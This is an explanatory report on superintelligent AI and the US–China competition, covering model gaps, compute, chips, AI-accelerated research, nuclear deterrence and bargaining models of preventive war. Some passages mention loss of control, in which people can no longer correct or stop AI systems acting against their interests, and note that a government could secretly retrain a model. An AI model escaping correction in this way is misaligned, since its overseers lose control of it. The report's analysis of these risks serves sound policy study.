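# Superintelligent AI, the international order and the US–China competition

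## Superintelligent AI and the two leading AI powers

Superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work, from physics and programming to persuasion and military planning. Nobody had publicly demonstrated such a system by December 2026. But companies in the United States and China are building AI that improves from month to month, and the two governments are each other's main rivals. If either government obtained superintelligence first, it might gain power over every other state. It might also fail to control what its companies had built.

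### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 AI experts put the chance of AI outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many people have since moved their estimates to within a decade, and a few think AGI already exists.

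The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. If AI systems take over part of the work of designing AI, the next systems will be better at that work and will build better successors in turn. The same loop could run through hardware if AI helps to design chips and run the factories that make them. Rapid, self-reinforcing progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant idea has to pass through procurement and production before it changes an economy or an army. That is a good reason to expect delays in those areas, but a weaker reason to think that AI research itself cannot speed up, since much of that research is software.

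A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which analysts measure in operations or chips. Running it also takes compute, so a country with more compute can run more copies. Some developers keep their models closed, running them on their own servers and selling access. Others release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Publication is hard to undo, and users who run a model privately can remove its safeguards. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, while the strongest American models are closed.

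The US government's term "Super Intelligence" (SI) can cause confusion because it refers to AI in general. On September 29, 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to use it as their term for artificial intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The term therefore covers a program that sorts job applications as well as the most advanced model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary company commitments from the same day, is also about AI in general.

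### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states, so a government that fears another has no equivalent of the police to call. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common ruler rather than chaos. Each state has to judge for itself whether others could harm it. Intentions are hard to read and can change with the next leader, so governments watch the balance of power, which is how military, economic and technical strength is divided among states, and which way it is moving.

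Precautions can then backfire. A parent who buys a heavy car to protect the children in a crash makes crashes more dangerous for people in smaller cars, and some of their drivers buy heavier cars in response. Nobody meant any harm, but the roads are no safer and the buyers have spent more. States face the same problem, called a security dilemma, when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond.

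AI fits this pattern closely because the same model can defend or attack a network, and an outsider cannot easily tell which use a government intends. Some writers argue that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues point out that the mere possibility could set off an intense security dilemma. Fear that a rival believed the argument would be enough to cause one, even if governments did not know whether the argument was right.

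AI capability is also hard to measure. Satellites can photograph missile silos and bombers, but researchers have to estimate a model's ability with imprecise tests. This makes it difficult to tell how far China is behind the United States.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The strongest public AI models as of December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all built by American companies. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 also came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

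A lag in months is how long ago an American company released a model about as good as today's best Chinese one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates it with a method from psychological testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then fits an ability θ to each model and a difficulty δ to each task, so that the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it.

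In April, CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. The test results DeepSeek reported implied a lag of only about two months.

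Most of that disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Answers to public questions can leak into training data, and developers can choose to report the tests on which their models do well. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two non-public sets of tasks. Eight months is therefore the better estimate, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

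The gap seems to have narrowed over the summer. In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated similar overall to an OpenAI model from six months earlier. In hacking ability, it matched an Anthropic model from four months earlier. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models now trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months for the best open-weight models from any country.

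Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. On Arena, a website where people vote on competing models' answers, K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and beat an Anthropic model that had been at the frontier weeks before, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI"; the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce quotes him in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

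However, K3 was well behind the best American models when British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, compared them in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to 28.5. In a second test, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code. The best American models achieved it in 20 cases on average. Fedasiuk's conclusion may hold for the work that most customers pay for, but the long, unaided tasks look like better evidence for strategic purposes.

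Press reports often give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. These percentages can't be converted into months, because when a test is nearly solved, all good models score near the top, and a few points can separate a new model from one that is half a year old.

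Estimates from November were less favourable to China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) also gave nine months as the upper end in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Tencent announced that month that its next model would be late. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research blames American chip restrictions for such delays. Four to nine months is probably the fairest range for the American lead in December 2026. It covers only released models, and a company's internal models can be well ahead of those it sells.

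### Compute, chips, energy and talent

The American lead is much larger in compute than in models, though analysts disagree about the size of the compute lead. The Federal Reserve estimated in October 2025 that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of roughly five to one (cited in Just Security). Wang put the ratio at seven to one in November 2026, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) put it at nine to one. The estimates may differ partly because of growth over the year and partly because of what each analyst counted. A count of the chips on a country's soil misses hardware that its companies rent abroad, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes Chinese developers renting hardware abroad as well as smuggling chips.

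American companies also appear to lead in spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or some 2% of US GDP. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

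The United States has a large lead in compute but is only a few months ahead in AI, because Chinese developers get more out of each chip and some of them use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack argues that compute will matter more as AI improves. Once AI systems do the research, more compute means more researchers and more experiments at once. It also means more AI workers in the economy and, if need be, in the armed forces. If that is right, the American position is stronger than a lead of a few months suggests. The argument depends on AI labour becoming good enough to replace people, and on the United States keeping its share of the chips.

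The United States has a wide lead over China in chips. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia, the American company whose designs dominate the market, sells chips five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and the multiple could reach 17 by 2027. The gap is partly due to American export controls. But the American lead depends on production abroad, because Nvidia does not make its own chips and relies mostly on factories in Taiwan, an island that Beijing claims.

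Even the best chips need electricity, and energy favours China in the longer run. American data centres used between 184 and 231 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with 140 in China, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*. But China generates about twice as much electricity overall, as the Washington Examiner's *America's AI future requires massive infrastructure investment* notes, and has spent years building power lines. The Carnegie Endowment warns that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit new construction in the United States.

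The United States and China are most closely matched in talent. American laboratories pay more and offer more compute, and Wang writes that both attract researchers from China. Yet even Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in tighter chip controls, describes Chinese laboratories as having world-class talent and says a lack of compute holds them back. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that China leads the world in AI patents and publications. China also has more companies near the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

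The two countries use these resources somewhat differently. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), American companies concentrate on the largest and most capable models, whereas China favours open models and rapid adoption. Kyle Chan noted in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026 that Beijing's national programmes aim to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Whether China is racing towards superintelligence at all is disputed.

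### What the rivalry puts in question

The value of such a lead is far from clear. At the extreme, it could be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. If superintelligence conferred such an advantage, being a few months ahead could permanently decide the competition. But a lead can also be lost. Drexel notes in *Promethean Rivalry* that the American nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was short-lived, yet he still concludes that the United States should extend its lead in AI as far as it can.

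Supporters and opponents of racing both fear a race to the bottom, in which each side drops its standards to keep up, but they disagree about whether a large American lead would prevent it or pursuing that lead would cause it. Drexel fears that near-equality with an uncooperative China would start such a race. Rendall and colleagues think that trying to be first would start one, and would also raise the risk of war and of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

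To contain the danger, governments and scholars have proposed denying rivals the means to build advanced AI, deterring them with threats of sabotage, talking to them, binding both sides by treaty, and building the most powerful systems jointly.

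## How a lead in AI could become power over other states

Being four to nine months ahead in AI gives the United States better software, but no direct power over China. People who expect such a lead to become a decisive strategic advantage think it would happen in steps. The country with the best models uses them to speed up its AI research, so its lead grows. Eventually its AI is so much better than anyone else's that the country can outproduce its rivals, break into their networks and defeat their armed forces. Every step has to work, but the evidence is fairly strong only for faster research. It is weak for a growing lead, and weakest for military dominance over a country with nuclear weapons.

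### Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By a decisive strategic advantage he meant one big enough for complete world domination. He described the growth of a system's intelligence, I, with a simple ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here O is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and R is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, O grows slowly. Once AI does most of it, O grows along with the system's intelligence, I. If R stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. But if R rises in proportion to I, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, intelligence grows only linearly.

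Bostrom compared how long the step to superintelligence would take with the gap between the leading project and the next one, which in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years. If the step took hours or days, the leader would finish before anyone else had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance side by side. If it took months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

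Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected millions of automated AI researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He argued that a country with a lead of a year or two by then might beat its opponents as easily as the American-led coalition beat Iraq in 1991. He thought superintelligence could threaten even nuclear deterrents, and concluded that the United States had to build it first.

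### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In 2024 this was mostly a forecast. The best evidence since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

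The evidence that METR could publish centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index of test scores. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as on the earlier trend, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or the company may tune its models to the tests less than others do.

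An outsider could easily have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation, but a foreign government without spies inside the company could have judged only from the released ones.

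METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

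Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore check the twofold figure better than its causes or how long it might last, which matter more to the strategic argument.

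Anthropic has its own threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

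On November 9 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. But the announcement is partly a forecast, and METR's measurement is better evidence.

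Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, shows that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour, L, and compute for experiments, E. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × E), so tripling it with the same experimental compute takes nine times as much labour.

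With different assumptions, Cotra gets four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic employees informally estimate about twelve. If AI continues to speed up the work that produces better AI, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year at one company is weak evidence for that conclusion, which also requires labour gains to keep growing faster than ideas get harder to find. The square root also means that extra AI labour helps most where there is plenty of compute for experiments, which favours the United States.

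### Why the lead may not grow

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the comparison doesn't show how fast Chinese developers are moving. If both sides speed up equally, the lag in months stays the same, but each month contains more progress. At twice the old pace, a seven-month lag represents as much progress as 14 months did before. The lag in months grows only if the leader speeds up more than its followers.

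So far it is hard to see a lead in AI helping the leader pull further ahead. The gap between released models did not clearly widen in the year when Anthropic's pace roughly doubled. The gap between unreleased models, which matter most for research, may have grown. Even so, anyone who expects the lead to compound has to explain why the public record doesn't clearly show it.

Imitation is a large part of how followers catch up. A follower knows which approaches worked and can skip many of the failures. It can read published research, hire people who worked for the leader, or distill the leader's models. Theft is even faster because a trained model is a file. A spy who copies it closes the gap in models at once, although the follower still needs compute to run it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from its spies in the American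 project. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived.

An intelligence explosion, the scenario that worried Bostrom and Aschenbrenner, could weaken these brakes. If months of progress took days, a rival would have little time to hire, copy or steal, and a model stolen a month earlier might be nearly useless.

### From better models to economic and military strength

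If the lead does grow, the economic gains could be enormous. In a 2023 survey of AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. A country whose economy grew several times faster than its rivals' would soon be far richer than any of them, and richer countries can afford larger armed forces.

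But the new ideas have to become products. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, describes the obstacles in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even if an AI found a brilliant way to coordinate swarms of drones, somebody would have to build factories, set up production and settle many small questions. Armed forces would then have to buy the drones and learn to fight with them. At every stage, people have conflicting interests and information that others lack. Greater intelligence does not remove those conflicts and may not even reveal them.

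Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whoever uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient than anyone else's. Doing so depends on government and industry as well as on AI models. Robots might eventually do the manufacturing, but they would have to be built first. China already has the larger manufacturing base and more electricity, which could offset much of the American lead in AI if the transition through factories is slow.

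Cyber operations avoid most of these delays, because an attacker can use a new hacking tool almost as soon as it works. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

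The best American models also did clearly better than China's Kimi K3 at attacking a simulated company network in British and American government tests. That suggests an American edge in cyberattacks, but breaking into a simulated company network is a long way from being able to shut down another country's networks at will.

Even a temporary edge could decide a battle. Fearon thinks that if just one side could remove all intruders from its own systems and disable the enemy's communications, its conventional forces would be much stronger, at least for a while. He expects both sides to be more cautious if each could get into the other's systems, because neither would know whether its own weapons would work. AI discoveries in cryptography may give attackers more options.

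### Submarines, mobile missiles and missile defence

Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to dominance. A country with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Its second strike is secure because some of its weapons are hidden, mainly on submarines and road-mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner and others have suggested that superintelligence could end this security. Better sensors and analysis might allow an attacker to find the submarines and launchers and destroy them all at once. A near-perfect missile defence might then stop any missiles that survived.

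Fearon thinks neither is likely, even for superintelligence. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work as planned in an operation nobody could test beforehand.

An attacker could be very likely to destroy any given nuclear-armed submarine and still have a large chance of missing at least one. Suppose a country has twelve at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all twelve is 0.95¹², or about 54%. That leaves about a 46% chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

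The attempts might not be independent, though, because a sensor that made the oceans transparent would probably find all the submarines. Fearon answers that the defender would adapt. It could deploy decoys, keep bombers in the air or hide weapons in new places. He passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. Generals could also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, which no AI could predict because it would lack the necessary information.

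Governments already keep the systems that control nuclear weapons partly separate from outside networks, and could separate them further to make a cyberattack harder. An attacker that did disable communications would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

An attacker can also adapt to missile defences, for example by using missiles that change course unpredictably and surrounding them with decoys. Even a perfect defence against missiles would not stop other means of attack, such as underwater drones or small bombs smuggled into the country in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

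One objection is that Fearon cannot know what a superintelligence would invent. He accepts that an AI able to control the minds of generals and leaders would defeat his argument. He replies that nobody can discuss policy sensibly if people may imagine any power that physics allows. He also argues that racing to get such powers would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough to let people trust even their own government with them. This is a fair point about what people can usefully plan for, but a superintelligence might still invent such powers.

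Timing is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument. The countermeasures he describes take time, and a small arsenal has less margin than a large one. If one country could find every launcher within months and the other needed years to hide them again, the second country's arsenal would be vulnerable in the meantime. However, the attacker also needs time to build sensors, missiles and interceptors in large numbers, and decoys are usually cheaper than the weapons that have to hit them. Fearon is probably right about countries with large and varied arsenals, but his case is weaker for countries with only a few weapons. Governments also might not believe him, so the fear of losing a deterrent could still provoke a preventive attack.

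Nuclear weapons also give a state less protection for places it cares less about. Fearon compares war between powerful states before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins. He compares war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. North Korea is tiny compared with the United States, but its leader would risk almost anything to stay in power, so an invasion would be extremely dangerous. Leaders may risk less for contested territory. Fearon thinks AI-guided targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, for example, although he expects AI to favour defenders in general because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross ground. A lead in AI might therefore decide a regional war without giving the winner power to rule the loser.

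### What a six-month lead is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on speed. Suppose one country's models are L months ahead of its rival's. The leader takes D₁ months to turn a new model into something its armed forces can use, and the rival takes D₂. The leader's head start in actual use is then:

H = L + D₂ − D₁

If AI in both countries improves at p times the old pace, a head start of H months amounts to p × H months of progress at the old pace. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

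| Case | L | p | D₁ | D₂ | Head start in use | Old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weapon | 6 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 6 months | 6 months |
| New weapon, rival deploys faster | 6 | 1 | 24 | 15 | Rival is 3 months ahead | None for the leader |
| Hacking tool, doubled pace | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Hacking tool, intelligence explosion | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
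| Same, but the rival steals each model after a month | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |

A six-month lead in AI models can leave a state five years ahead in hacking tools or three months behind in weapons. The time to deploy also determines how much warning a rival gets. If a hacking tool takes a month to deploy and a weapon takes two years, a rival that learns of the new model on the first day has that long to prepare for each. Even in an intelligence explosion, a weapon that took two years to build would give the rival time to disperse its launchers and deploy decoys, with help from its own improving AI.

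## Why a fast shift in power raises the risk of war

A government that learns of its rival's new AI model could use the warning time to hide its missile launchers or to attack. A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way. But Fearon argues that a coming shift in power doesn't explain a war on its own, because the two sides could usually find a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

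### Why a deal usually exists

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and war would cost them c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

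Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is private information. If both players are sure they would win, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. Talking may not settle the matter, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. Before the war of 1904–05, Russia underrated the Japanese army. Japan's leaders couldn't correct the mistake by describing their forces, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how Japan planned to win might also have ruined the plan.

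The other reason is the commitment problem. A state cannot bind itself now not to exploit greater power later. This can cause a war even when both sides agree exactly on how strong each is and will be.

### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states are contesting a prize worth 1 in each period, such as the revenue from a border region, now and for N later periods. The declining state would win a war with probability d₁ now and d₂ later. A war has a one-off cost c, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. The declining state attacks now if:

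d₁(1 + N) − c > 1 + max(0, N·d₂ − c)

The left side is the expected value of attacking now, and the right side is the most that the declining state can expect if it waits. The rising state can offer it the whole prize for the current period, which is worth 1. Later, the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could then get by fighting, or nothing if the declining state would expect to lose more than it gained.

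Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each of 11 periods. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war in the first period and a 10% chance after that, and war would reduce each side's total by 0.5. Attacking in the first period is worth 5.0 to the declining state and waiting is worth 1.5, so it attacks. Both states would do better with an even split in every period, which would give each of them 5.5. The rising state could promise that split, but from the second period it would have a 90% chance of winning a war, and no court could enforce the promise.

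If war costs 6, attacking is worth −0.5 and waiting is worth 1, so the declining state accepts its decline. With these chances of winning, it attacks only if war costs less than 4.5.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in ten equal steps rather than all at once. After the first step its chance is still 0.46, so waiting is worth 1 + 10 × 0.46 − 0.5 = 5.1, slightly more than the 5.0 it would get from attacking. The same holds at every later step. The rising state can use the current prize to compensate the declining state for a small loss of power, but not for a large, sudden one.

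| Case | Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden decline, cheap war | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | War |
| Sudden decline, costly war | 6 | −0.5 | 1 | Peace |
| Sudden decline, costly war, prize ten times as large | 6 | 49 | 14 | War |
| Gradual decline, cheap war | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 | Peace |

This argument applies even if the declining state doesn't fear an invasion. Fearon points out that Iraq was never going to invade the United States after taking Kuwait in 1990. In his view, Washington fought to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to dictate terms later. A state that expected its rival to get superintelligence might likewise fear the deals it would have to accept, even if it was sure its nuclear weapons would prevent conquest.

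### Nuclear weapons and limited attacks

The losses from an all-out war between nuclear powers would be far higher than 4.5 on this scale, and probably higher than the whole prize, which is worth 11. The model therefore gives a strong reason to expect peace between the United States and China, even if one of them is about to fall far behind.

But how much the harm a war would do deters leaders depends on what is at stake, as the table's third case shows. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would decide whether their state survived might accept risks that they would reject in a dispute over a border region. They would still need to expect that an attack would not start a nuclear war, since that would destroy the state they were trying to save.

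The model also treats war as a single choice with a single cost, whereas real governments can choose smaller attacks, such as hacking a data centre, sabotaging its power supply or killing a leading researcher. Suppose such an attack costs 0.5 in itself but has a probability q of escalating into a nuclear war that costs 100. Its expected cost is 0.5 + 100q. If the attack is as likely to succeed as the war in the example, its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost whenever q is below 4%, so a leader who would never choose nuclear war might still accept a 3% risk of one.

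Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that an attacker may be able to keep a limited attack secret, which makes such an attack harder to deter with threats of retaliation. Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

Two further omissions make the model too pessimistic. In the model, the declining state can only fight or give in, but a real one can also spy, copy, buy chips or speed up its own research. The model also leaves out the rising state's option to grow more slowly or share some of its gains. Any of these actions would make the loss of power smaller or more gradual, and so make an attack less attractive.

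### What AI does to the bargain

AI makes private information a harder problem. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite pictures show the size of a data centre but not which programs are running inside. A government can't easily prove its strength in cyber operations either. If it demonstrates a way into its rival's networks, the rival will close it, which is the same kind of problem Japan faced in 1904.

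Both sides might therefore enter a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state could go into a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems, so its estimate of its own chances would be wrong from the start.

An advantage to attacking first also makes agreement harder. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = $50 to each player, so an even split is the only deal that neither has a reason to break. If the advantage were any larger, there would be no such deal. Cyber weapons that work only once, against an opponent who doesn't expect them, could create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself, and notes that even in July 1914 leaders began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis.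 He thinks it is more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

Superintelligence differs most from earlier technologies in the commitment problem it creates. States that break treaties today may lose trade and allies. The LessWrong essay argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so its earlier promises would be worth little. According to the essay, a state that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. That estimate seems too high, given the obstacles that nuclear weapons and industrial production would pose, but the commitment problem would still arise if a rival believed it.

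The essay suggests two ways to make promises credible. Better lie detection might show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, and developers might train an AI to refuse to help its own country overpower others. But leaders change their minds, and a government that controls a model could retrain it in secret, so foreign inspectors would have to be able to keep checking the model.

As AI research speeds up, a lead of a given number of months amounts to more progress, so it can become dangerous without getting longer. A rival that had expected to stay a little behind would suddenly face something like the collapse in the first row of the table.

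### Would leaders attack over software?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways the race to AGI could lead to preventive war. They concluded that preventive war was unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

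That second finding may seem surprising, since the state that is behind has more to fear. One likely explanation is that the leader could use its AGI to attack more effectively and lose less in doing so, and would know from experience what the technology could do. The state that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent while guessing what AGI could do. The nuclear precedent is somewhat reassuring, since the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

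RAND, an American policy research organisation, later published a version of the study with the same findings, titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which the risk depends: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond closely to the terms in the model. The fourth explains why the same shift can be harmless between friendly countries, such as the United States and Britain.

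According to the RAND study, the risk of war is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep those gains. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks superintelligence is more likely to spread slowly. He expects it to emerge in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so there would be no single moment when a government would conclude that it had to strike now or lose for good. The political scientist Jack Levy has found that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross a clear threshold, and gives the acquisition of nuclear weapons as the clearest example. Other states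 can easily detect a nuclear test, but nobody has an equivalent way to tell when a state has achieved superintelligence.

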